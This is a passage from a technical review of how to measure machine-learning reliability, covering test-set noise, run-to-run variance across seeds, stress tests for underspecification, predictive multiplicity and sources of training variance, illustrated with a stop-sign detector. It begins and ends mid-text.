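*λ* = Σᵢ Opᵢ *λ*ᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability of cell *i* and *λ*ᵢ is the error rate inside it.

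On an artificial problem with 62,500 cells, Dong and colleagues estimated an error probability of 0.49%, although the classifier got 1.8% of the test data wrong. They attribute the low error rates within cells to the model's robustness, but their method may also underestimate error. Most cells contain no data, and a vote among the model's own predictions decides what counts as the correct answer for an empty cell, so an empty cell where the model is consistently wrong is scored as correct. Their 97.5% upper limit, 0.4899%, is also doubtful. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but their formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give about 0.88%. The published limit is right only if the listed variances are actually standard deviations.

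They also assume that the available data match the operational profile, and admit that this may fail because developers often collect balanced training sets. A developer who knows the profile can correct for a mismatch. Zhao notes that a developer may test failure-prone cases more often than users meet them, then weight the results by how often those cases occur in use. For the stop-sign detector, that would mean photographing several hundred snow-covered signs but giving their results only 3% of the total weight.

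A single failure rate can hide both weak situations and situations with little data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, record successes and failures in each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. They applied the method to a detector trained on BDD100K, a large set of driving images.

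For each situation, the method gives an estimate and an uncertainty score, and an assessor needs both. It usually starts by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real counts. For the snow-covered signs, the estimate is 59/62, or 95.2%, which is just above the requirement even though the exact lower bound is 89.9%. The uncertainty score is 2/62, about 3%, compared with 0.1% for the full test set.

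Whether the same detector passes can also depend on the profile. On a mountain route where snow covers half the signs, averaging the lower bounds for snow-covered signs and for all others gives a cautious estimate of 92.8%. The evidence therefore no longer supports the 95% claim, even though the weights have not changed. Retraining has a more drastic effect because it replaces the tested model. Under this view, the new model needs its own test on signs that the developer has not already used to improve it.

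## The view that most run-to-run variation is test-set noise

When a developer tests thirty detectors on the same 2,000 signs, the scores will vary even if the detectors are equally good overall. Training may change only which signs each one misses, in which case some will score higher by luck on a limited test set. Keller Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, argued that such luck explains most of the variation between runs of ordinary image classifiers. The subtitle called the variation "harmless and inevitable". Jordan later retitled the paper *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and cut a remark from the abstract that the variation matters less in practice than researchers had thought, but kept the main result.

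Someone who thinks only the frozen model needs evidence ignores the models from other training runs because they are not in the car. Jordan's result gives a different reason to ignore them, because it implies they would have performed almost identically.

### Whether lucky runs stay lucky

Jordan trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each, changing only the seed. The models averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. Some scored above 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

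To test whether those models were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves and scored every model on both. A better model should do well on both halves. But the top quarter of models on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best model on the first half was not above average on the second. Picking the highest scorer would therefore have gained almost nothing on new images.

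The result depended on training length. After only four epochs, models that did well on one half of the test set usually did well on the other, so stopping early did produce models of different quality.

### Separating noise from real differences

The split test shows that the real differences are small, and Jordan also found a way to measure them. The method starts with *ε*ᵢ, the share of runs whose model gets test image *i* wrong. If half the runs get the image wrong, each new run's result on it is like a coin flip.

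Jordan hypothesizes that, across training runs, errors on different test images are nearly independent, so knowing that a model got one image wrong barely helps predict whether it will get another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the models classified one test image correctly and 60.7% did so for another. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the models should get both right, and 21.83% did.

The variance of one such coin flip is *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ), and the variances of independent flips add up. With *n* test images, independent errors alone would give the measured error rate a variance between runs of

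*V*ᵢₙ𝒹 = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)

Real differences in quality add to this, because a worse model tends to get more images wrong throughout the test set. Jordan therefore estimates the true between-run variance from the excess:

*σ*² = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (*V*ₒᵦₛ − *V*ᵢₙ𝒹)

Here *V*ₒᵦₛ is the variance observed across runs on the test set. Jordan proved that the estimate is right on average over random test sets.

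The 64-epoch models had an observed standard deviation of 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 expected if errors were independent. The real differences between models therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.034 points (the square root of 0.149² − 0.145²), close to the 0.033 that Jordan calculated from unrounded figures. They account for about a twentieth of the variance. The table also gives results for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and for two sizes of BERT that Jordan trained further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

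| Pipeline | Runs | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.118 points | 0.034 points |
| BERT-Base | 1,000 | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 1,000 | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The same calculation is easier to follow with invented numbers for the stop-sign test. Suppose every run misses the same 20 signs, half the runs miss each of another 100 signs, and every run finds the rest. The average is 70 misses. If the errors are independent, the variance is 100 × ¼ = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 signs. If the runs vary by about that much, there is no evidence that any detector is better than another. If the standard deviation is 13 signs, the unexplained part is √(169 −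 25) = 12 signs, or 0.6 percentage points.

Jordan also checked every pair of CIFAR-10 test images and found that only five of the nearly 50 million departed from independence by two percentage points or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because tiny correlations add up. If every pair departed by 0.01 percentage points in the same direction, true accuracy would have a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. The comparison of variances is more convincing because it includes all the pairs at once.

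A developer with 30 runs could not match Jordan's precision, because a standard deviation calculated from 30 runs is typically off by about 13%, while the observed and predicted figures for CIFAR-10 differ by about 3%. The developer could detect a very unstable pipeline, but could not confirm that real differences are as small as 0.033 points. The method also assumes that test examples are independent draws, so it would count correlated errors on video frames that show the same sign as a real difference between detectors.

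Runs can agree on an inaccurate score. If the 2,000 signs happen to be unusually easy, all thirty detectors will score too high. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that testing language models from different training seeds on the same questions cannot show the error that comes from the choice of questions.

### Why calibration makes some noise unavoidable

Jordan's explanation for the coin-flip images is that many models from one pipeline are roughly calibrated as a group. If 30% of the models label certain images "cat", about 30% of those images are cats. The models must therefore disagree on images that they cannot classify reliably as a group.

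With two classes, this gives a simple formula. Take the inputs that a share *q* of runs label positive. If the runs are calibrated, a share *q* of those inputs really are positive. A random run gets a positive input wrong with probability 1 − *q* and a negative one wrong with probability *q*, so its average error on these inputs is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The variance of its error on any one of them is *q*(1 − *q*), exactly half as much. Averaging over all inputs and dividing by the size of the test set gives

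variance on the test set ≈ err / (2*n*)

where err is the pipeline's average error rate. The exact formula also includes the true between-run variance, which the approximation treats as negligible. For a two-class problem with a 3.5% error rate and 2,000 test examples, the expected standard deviation is √(0.035/4,000), or about 0.30 percentage points. The formula needs examples of both classes, so it doesn't apply to a test set that contains only stop signs.

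Jordan checked the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in the measured spread. For more than two classes, the proof gives only a minimum variance, err/(*nk*) for *k* classes. On the full CIFAR-10 task, this gives a minimum standard deviation of about 0.075 points, half the observed 0.149.

Jordan's proof needs calibration to hold within each class, but in practice calibration is only approximate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that it holds less well within single classes than across all classes together. However, a later experiment supports the link between calibration and noise. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), Jordan averaged each model's predictions over altered copies of every test image. The test scores then varied less between runs and calibration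 got worse, as the argument implies.

### Picard's lucky seeds

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) seems to contradict this view. Picard trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 different seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that computer-vision researchers would normally count as a significant improvement. In 500 longer runs, accuracies ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%, and the spread did not narrow after accuracy stopped rising. Picard concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others".

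Picard scored every model on the same images, so the study could not distinguish better models from those that happened to do well on those images. Jordan's analysis suggests that most of the gap between the best and worst scores was due to chance. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with Picard's standard deviation of 0.23 points would typically span about 1.8 points, which is the range Picard found, so the extreme scores can be explained without exceptional seeds. Noise from a fixed test set would also persist after accuracy had levelled off.

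Jordan did not reanalyse Picard's models, and each of Picard's 10,000 runs took only 30 seconds, so some of the variation in their scores may reflect real differences between the models. But Picard's warning about publishing the best of many scores holds whether the variation is noise or real.

### Where the differences are real

The view fails for BERT-Large, one of the pipelines in Jordan's own study. BERT-Large had about 100 times as much true between-run variance as BERT-Base, and its test accuracy varied by more than 15 points. Bethard's advice to search over seeds makes sense for such a pipeline. It would have achieved very little for BERT-Base, because the 15% of runs that did best on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

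The raw spread of scores can hide such a problem. When Jordan doubled the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy increased fivefold. True accuracy also varied more between runs on unfamiliar images. For the ImageNet models, its standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on a set of sketches, a difference Jordan could not explain.

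Accuracy may also be an unusually stable property. Le and Cao repeated Jordan's split test on the number of images for which they could prove a network robust to small changes. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the two halves was 97% to 99%, against the 3% they cite for Jordan's accuracy scores. Networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, so the differences in provable robustness were real, and choosing the network with the best score would have gained some robustness. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation ranged from 31% to 83%. A lower correlation means that more of the spread is noise, although Le and Cao take the lower figures as a further reason for concern. Ten networks are also too few to estimate the correlation well.

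### Evidence since 2023

The closest replication is Jordan's own *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, which reports 10,000 runs of each of six versions of a much faster pipeline. By its published standard deviations, true variance was at least 18 times smaller than test-set variance in every version. Training lasted at most 20 epochs, so true variance can be small without long training if the pipeline converges quickly. No independent group seems to have repeated the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet measurements on a similar scale.

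*Beyond Differences* (2026), a study from another field, compares methods for predicting how much a treatment changes each person's behaviour. The choice of test data accounted for a median of 88% of the variance in the differences between methods on one measure and 70% on another. These shares are not directly comparable with Jordan's because each seed also drew a new test set, but they also suggest that a developer may learn more from extra test data than from extra runs.

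Results for language models are mixed. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The pairs showed significant differences more often than chance would produce on one set of questions, and less often on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining with new seeds moved scores by about twice the sampling error researchers usually quote. Independent errors cannot explain a spread that large, because they never produce more variance than the binomial formula gives for a test set of the same size. Unless the study had too few runs to measure the spread well, the models really differed. Developers can apply the same check to their own components. For a detector that finds 96.5% of 2,000 signs, the binomial limit is a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points, and a spread clearly above that indicates real differences between the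 trained models.

Robots allow a more direct check, because researchers can test the same trained model again. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) did this for several methods of teaching a robot arm from recorded examples. Results for one method, Diffusion Policy, varied both between seeds and between tests of the same model. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while another failed all 10, both initially and on a re-test. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed succeeded 7 times against the first seed's 3, which made it look much better, but it succeeded only twice when the researchers re-tested it six days later. For another method, π0.5, they could not detect a difference between the trained models.

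These results make it hard to assume that a new pipeline is stable. A developer who trains once cannot tell whether the pipeline behaves like BERT-Base or BERT-Large, so relying on one run is justified only if someone has already run that pipeline, or a very similar one, many times.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Even in a stable pipeline, the models differ on individual inputs, as Summers and Dinneen's did. When Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 models for 128 epochs with different seeds, the two models in a pair disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that training quickly becomes less sensitive to the tiny changes that can cause such differences.

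Two runs can disagree this much and still be equally accurate because their mistakes balance out. In the stop-sign example, half the runs miss each of 100 difficult signs. On average, two detectors would each miss 50 of them, including 25 that the other finds.

A small overall variance can also hide a larger one in rare conditions. If snow-covered signs make up 3% of the total and all the real variation between runs occurs there, an overall standard deviation of 0.033 points corresponds to 1.1 points on those signs.

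A change in which signs the detector misses makes no difference to a manufacturer concerned only with the average over all journeys. It matters more to a driver who passes the same difficult sign every day, because after retraining the car could regularly miss a sign it had always detected. A manufacturer that has checked particular signs, for instance after an accident, would therefore have to check them again after retraining, even if the overall score is unchanged.

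## The view that variation under stress tests exposes missing requirements

Thirty training runs can produce detectors that score nearly equally on 2,000 ordinary signs but behave very differently in snow. The work of D'Amour and colleagues supports the view that this difference is the most useful thing a developer can learn from repeated training, because it reveals a gap in the requirements. If neither the training data nor the tests determine how the detector must treat a snow-covered sign, its behavior depends on chance in each run.

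On this view, the extra runs serve mainly to reveal missing requirements. If the detectors agree on ordinary signs but disagree in snow, the developer should write the missing requirement, for example that the detector must find 95% of snow-covered signs. The developer should then add snowy photographs to the training data, train several models again and check whether they still disagree.

Testing the deployed detector in snow shows how well that detector performs there, which may be enough for someone who cares only about the frozen model. The test does not show whether the performance comes from the training data or from a lucky seed, and the developer needs to know which before retraining the detector.

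D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to build a stress test. A developer can score an important subset of the data separately, such as images of snow-covered signs. They can also collect data under changed conditions, such as images from a new camera. Or they can alter one thing in an input, such as by putting a sticker on a sign, and check how the prediction changes.

### Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar cameras

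D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a huge collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. The stress tests used versions of the ordinary test photographs that software had heavily degraded. The table shows mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

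| Test photographs | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |

The ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much in accuracy on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Chance can't explain this, because independent errors on 50,000 photographs would give a standard deviation below 0.2 points. BiT varied most on low-contrast photographs, so the two pipelines left different behaviors unspecified. Brightening the photographs lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 15 points with little variation between runs, so a single run would have revealed that weakness.

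The scatter had little practical importance here, because a ResNet-50 that recognises a fifth of pixelated photographs is unusable whichever seed produced it. But the scatter does show the developer that high accuracy on ordinary photographs does not determine how the network handles pixelated ones.

The medical experiments were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a random diseased eye a higher score than a random healthy one. AUC varied more between runs on the new camera's images than on the ordinary test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, and a smaller test set by itself produces more variation. The difference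 was still significant after the researchers accounted for this (p = 0.007).

They also trained ten models to identify skin conditions. Overall accuracy varied little, but accuracy within some skin types varied more, particularly types II and IV on a standard six-step scale. Sampling noise could account for the spread on type II, so of the two, only type IV could be evidence of a real difference between models.

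A developer with a small stress test needs the same check. If 30 detectors find an average of 90% of 60 snow-covered signs, independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.9 percentage points across the detectors.

### One hundred runs of BERT

In the clearest example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same copy of BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. Accuracy on 9,815 ordinary sentence pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

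McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on this shortcut will predict that it does. Guessing would score 50%. On pairs like this one, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On pairs with an extra phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

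The standard deviation on the swapped pairs was 17 points. Independent errors could have produced a standard deviation of no more than about 4 points, even if the test had contained only 100 such pairs. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 fine-tuning runs of BERT-Large and also found wide variation.

The shortcut often works on ordinary sentences, so models with and without it can pass the ordinary test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that those that handled word order relatively well and those that failed badly lay in separate basins, regions of good weights with worse weights between them. This fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation that training has many equally good stopping points and reaches one of them by chance.

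Picking the best run would not have solved the problem, since even 66% is only modestly better than guessing. McCoy and colleagues suggest using networks with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. The stop-sign developer could apply the second suggestion by adding more photographs of snow.

### Errors that every run shares

Runs can also agree because they all make the same mistake. HANS includes passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. All 100 models scored between 0% and 4% on these. A developer who looked only for variation between runs would have missed a nearly total failure.

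On the ordinary test, too, all 100 models got the same 526 pairs wrong, about a third of the errors in an average run. Some of those pairs probably have incorrect labels, but others need knowledge the models lacked, such as how long a forearm is.

Shared errors are to be expected when the training data favour the wrong answer, as they did with the surgical ink in skin-cancer images. A common starting point can have the same effect. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models with three seeds each to test how much their cognitive biases, such as preferring an option because of how the question frames it, depend on chance. It attributes the biases mainly to pretraining, the first stage of training, which all the fine-tuning runs share. Repeating the fine-tuning would not reveal a bias the model already had. McCoy and colleagues likewise suspected that their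 models would have varied more if they had repeated BERT's pretraining.

If stress-test scores vary across seeds by more than test noise can explain, that is good evidence that the requirements leave something unspecified. Similar scores are only weak evidence of correct behaviour, because models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same inputs. The developer therefore has to check how high the scores are as well as how much they vary.

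### Counting conflicting predictions

Researchers who study decisions about individual people describe disagreement between equally good models more exactly. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines a problem as having predictive multiplicity when models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same input.

They start with a baseline model *h*₀, the one that a developer would normally deploy, and an error tolerance *ε*. The competing models are all those of the chosen type whose error rate is at most *ε* above the baseline's. Call this set *S*. For *n* inputs, the two measures are

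ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max over *h* in *S* of 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over *h* in *S* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two models conflict and 0 when they agree. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one competitor conflicts with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competitor.

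In the invented example below, four detectors process ten frames, each containing a stop sign. Every detector misses three signs, so all four count as competing models even with a tolerance of zero. Frames 4 and 5 show snow-covered signs.

| Frame | Deployed model | Run B | Run C | Run D | Any conflict with the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | missed | found | found | yes |
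| 2 | missed | found | found | missed | yes |
| 3 | found | missed | found | found | yes |
| 4 (snow) | found | found | missed | found | yes |
| 5 (snow) | found | found | missed | found | yes |
| 6 | found | found | found | missed | yes |
| 7 | found | found | found | found | no |
| 8 | found | found | found | found | no |
| 9 | found | found | found | found | no |
| 10 | missed | missed | missed | missed | no |

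Six of the ten frames have a conflict, so ambiguity is 60%. Run B conflicts with the deployed model on two frames, run C on four and run D on two, so discrepancy is 40%. Frame 10 adds nothing to either measure, although every detector misses the sign.

If the developer adds a requirement that the detector must find both snow-covered signs, Run C no longer qualifies, so ambiguity falls to 40% and discrepancy to 20%. With the baseline unchanged, an extra requirement can only remove competitors, so neither measure can rise. The remaining conflicts show what the requirements still don't specify.

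Marx and colleagues applied the measures to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Among simple linear models within one percentage point of the lowest error rate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The choice among these nearly equal models would therefore affect the prediction for almost half the people in the data.

Those figures came from an exact search over all the linear models. Training 1,100 models with different settings and comparing the good ones gave only 10% and 7%. Thirty training runs are also a sample, so they can reveal conflicts but cannot show that none exist. The exact figures have a different drawback for a developer, because they include models the pipeline might never produce.

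The result also depends on how equally good models are defined. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to risk scores and finds that they vary considerably with the performance metric used to select the competing models. A developer who reports ambiguity therefore has to state the performance requirement used to select those models.

### Conditions that nobody thought to test

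A stress test can find only the problems that its designers thought to look for. HANS, for example, targets three shortcuts that its designers already suspected. D'Amour and colleagues discuss this limit themselves, and they found only weak correlations between results on different stress tests. A detector that does well in snow may do badly in fog, and stress tests will miss this if the developer did not think to include fog.

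Comparing runs can help with this because disagreements can be found without labels. The developer could run all 30 detectors on unlabelled footage from ordinary driving and have people examine the frames where they disagree. That might reveal conditions nobody had listed, such as signs behind a wire fence or in the glare of a shop window. The method misses errors like the one in frame 10, and it cannot find problems with snow if the footage contains none.

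### How stable a single prediction is

Ambiguity treats a conflict as a yes-or-no matter, but most detectors produce a confidence score first. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, define stability for such scores. Let *F*(*D*, *s*)(*x*) be the prediction, between 0 and 1, for input *x* after training on data *D* with seed *s*. The algorithm is random seed (*ε*, *δ*)-stable on a test set if, for every *x* in that set and two randomly chosen seeds *s* and *s*′,

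P(|*F*(*D*, *s*)(*x*) − *F*(*D*, *s*′)(*x*)| ≥ *ε*) ≤ *δ*

With *ε* and *δ* both set to 0.1, at most 10% of pairs of runs may differ in score by 0.1 or more on any given frame. The condition must hold for every input, so a single snow-covered sign with erratic scores violates it, even if average accuracy is stable.

Williams and Schuler first argue that an algorithm is stable if its predictions vary little enough between seeds. Their formula for the permitted variance is unusable at these settings because it gives a negative number. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows instead that a variance of at most *δε*²/2 is enough for stability. Here that means a standard deviation of no more than about 0.022 in each frame's confidence score.

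Their second result gives a way to make any such algorithm stable. The developer trains *V* models, each with its own seed and its own random part of the data, and averages their predictions. For *k* test inputs, it is enough that

*V* ≥ (ln(2*k*/*δ*)/*ε*²) × (4*v*² + 2*ε*/3)

where *v*² is the largest variance of a single model's prediction on any of the inputs. That variance cannot exceed ¼, so 320 models are always enough for one input when *ε* and *δ* are 0.1. Williams and Schuler tried this with a small neural network and reached the intended stability.

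Running 320 networks on every frame would be impractical in a car. Averaging their outputs can also hide a missing requirement. If half the models give a snow-covered sign a confidence of 0.9 and half give it 0.3, the average will be close to 0.6 every time, even though nobody has decided how the detector should treat snow.

### Groups of speakers

Unstable behaviour can affect some groups of people more than others. In one of Marx and colleagues' datasets, on re-arrest for violent crime, the choice between models that performed almost equally well affected the predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

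*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) measured the effect of the seed directly by fine-tuning Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recogniser built on a language model, with six seeds on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. On other audiobook recordings, the six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points in word error rate, which is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the best audiobook score did worst. Three runs of a model four times as large showed the same pattern, with ranges of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

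They also used Fair-Speech, a dataset that records each speaker's ethnicity, gender and age. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, and that rate differed by 4.68 points between the best and worst runs. A conventional 95% interval from one run was only 1.76 points wide, because it covers uncertainty about the test recordings but not about training.

Ginjala and colleagues compared the seed's effect with that of a design choice, how much the system compresses audio. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three compression levels. For each model, they calculated the gap between the highest and lowest error rates of any ethnic group and divided it by the overall error rate. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this measure and compression for 8.3%. Compression accounted for most of the variation in the equivalent measures for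 gender (87.5%) and age (90.8%). With only one run per combination, the study could not separate interactions between seed and compression from other random variation.

Test noise probably doesn't explain the differences between runs. When the researchers enlarged their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the uncertainty from the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. That check used the ratio of the highest accent-group error rate to the lowest, and this ratio closely followed overall accuracy. The check therefore confirms that the runs differed in quality on accented speech, but provides little evidence about unfairness as a separate property.

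Other recent work shows why a developer should report the average drop in scores on unfamiliar data as well as the variation between seeds. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal signals to estimate how reliable its answers are. The scores varied more between seeds as the test data became less like the training data, but the overall pattern of decline was the same across seeds. A single run would have revealed the decline, but more runs were needed to show how much its size depended on chance.

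If unsettled behaviour causes the scatter, training data that cover the behaviour should reduce it. Ginjala and colleagues' results support this only in part. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings made the seed's effect 1.37 times as large. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. For the ethnicity gap, however, the smallest difference between two single runs that would exceed seed variation fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. The seed's effect on that gap was still 1.08 times compression's, down from 2.82 times at 460 hours, mainly because compression's effect grew. An experiment that varied the mix of recordings while holding their number constant was inconclusive with six seeds, so it is unclear whether variety or quantity made the difference.

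## How much variance comes from initialization, data order, data splits and hardware

To measure how much a stop-sign detector varies, a developer must first decide whether to change the initial weights, the order of the photographs, the data split or the hardware between training runs. The views described so far differ on which of these sources matter. Researchers who report distributions over runs usually change only the seed. Those who think most variation is test-set noise expect the choice of test data to matter most. Anyone who wants evidence only about the frozen model would consider only the test data.

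### Resampling the data and changing the seed

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, compares sources of variance on five tasks. Two are image tasks, classifying CIFAR-10 pictures and labelling every pixel of a photograph. Two use BERT to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether one text follows from another (RTE). In the fifth, a small network predicts how strongly protein fragments bind to immune-system molecules. For each source, the researchers trained 200 models, changing only that source's seed. The experiments took about eight years of GPU time.

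One study used the bootstrap to imitate collecting a new dataset. It drew a training set at random from the available examples, with repeats allowed, and tested the model on examples that were not drawn. This resampling produced the most variance of the sources it compared. Initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order.

They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times for each of three common search methods, with up to 200 trials per search and all other seeds fixed. On average, the searches produced as much variance as the initial weights, but this comparison is rough because a variance calculated from 20 repeats is typically off by about a third. In most cases the spread stopped changing before 50 trials, so a longer search would not have reduced it.

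The large effect of the data may not come from the training data alone, because each bootstrap draw also changes the test set. On the three classification tasks, the binomial formula for test-sampling noise predicted the spread reasonably well, so most of the spread probably came from the limited number of test examples rather than from better or worse training data. A larger test set would reduce this spread.

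The bootstrap is also an imperfect substitute for new data. On CIFAR-10, sampling with replacement left about 29,000 distinct training images out of the dataset's 60,000. For a sign detector, resampling photographs from the same drives would not show the effect of a different winter or city.

The share of variance attributed to initial weights may be too low for networks trained from scratch, because some of the networks tested started from pretrained weights. The two BERT tasks started from the same released copy, with new random weights only in the small final layer, and the pixel-labelling network started from weights trained on ImageNet. Hawkins's developer also started from an existing network, one used in a truck.

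### Why a hundred seeds can be worth two runs

Suppose a developer searches for hyperparameters once and then trains *k* models with those settings. The settings may suit the task unusually well or badly, and all *k* models share that luck. The score of run *i* is then

*score*ᵢ = *μ* + *c* + *e*ᵢ

where *μ* is the average over all the choices the developer might have made, *c* is the effect of the shared choice and *e*ᵢ is the effect of everything that changes between runs. Averaging over the runs reduces only the last part:

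Var(average) = Var(*c*) + Var(*e*)/*k*

Let *σ*² be the total variance of one score and *ρ* the share of it that comes from *c*. That share is also the correlation between two runs with the same settings. Substituting *ρσ*² for Var(*c*) and (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² for Var(*e*) gives the formula in Bouthillier and colleagues:

Var(average) = *σ*²/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) *ρσ*²

As *k* grows, the variance approaches *ρσ*². The formula has the same form as the one for repeated frames of one sign, so averaging *k* correlated runs gives the same variance as averaging *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/*ρ*. The table shows the standard error of the average (its typical distance from *μ*) if single scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point.

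| Runs | Independent runs | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

If the scores of runs that share a choice have a correlation of 0.5, going from 30 runs to 100 barely reduces the standard error of their mean. The developer would not notice the problem from the scores, because the shared choice makes them similar. Thirty such runs would appear to have a standard error of 0.13 points, when the true figure is 0.72.

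Correlations this high occurred in experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues. When they changed only the initial weights, up to 100 runs were equivalent to about two fully independent repeats, even on RTE, the task where this method did best. Changing the data split raised the equivalent to between two and ten repeats, depending on the task, and changing everything except the hyperparameters gave between two and 100. Randomizing more sources of variation made the average more accurate because the runs shared fewer random choices.

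"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends repeating the hyperparameter search for every run where possible, and reusing the settings from a single search only when repeating it would take too much compute. A hundred runs took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with one shared search. Sharing one search matched repeating it only on the protein task, where the search probably mattered little.

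The formula concerns the average performance of a procedure. Bouthillier and colleagues say their framework does not apply to a model trained and supplied by someone else, because only the test data can vary. The same limitation largely applies when an assessor evaluates one frozen detector. But if the manufacturer claims that next year's retrained detector will probably be as good, thirty seeds on one dataset are weaker evidence than they seem.

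### One source at a time, or all combinations

The shares that Bouthillier and colleagues measured do not add up to the total variance. This is a general problem with varying one source at a time, because sources can interact. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) notes that the effect of shuffling the data, for example, depends on which examples a developer picks.

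A crossed design can measure such interactions. The developer trains a model for every combination of, say, three sets of initial weights and three data orders. The invented figures below show how many signs out of 2,000 each model missed.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 70 | 60 | 68 | 66 |
| Weights 2 | 62 | 70 | 78 | 70 |
| Weights 3 | 72 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
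| Average | 68 | 70 | 72 | 70 |

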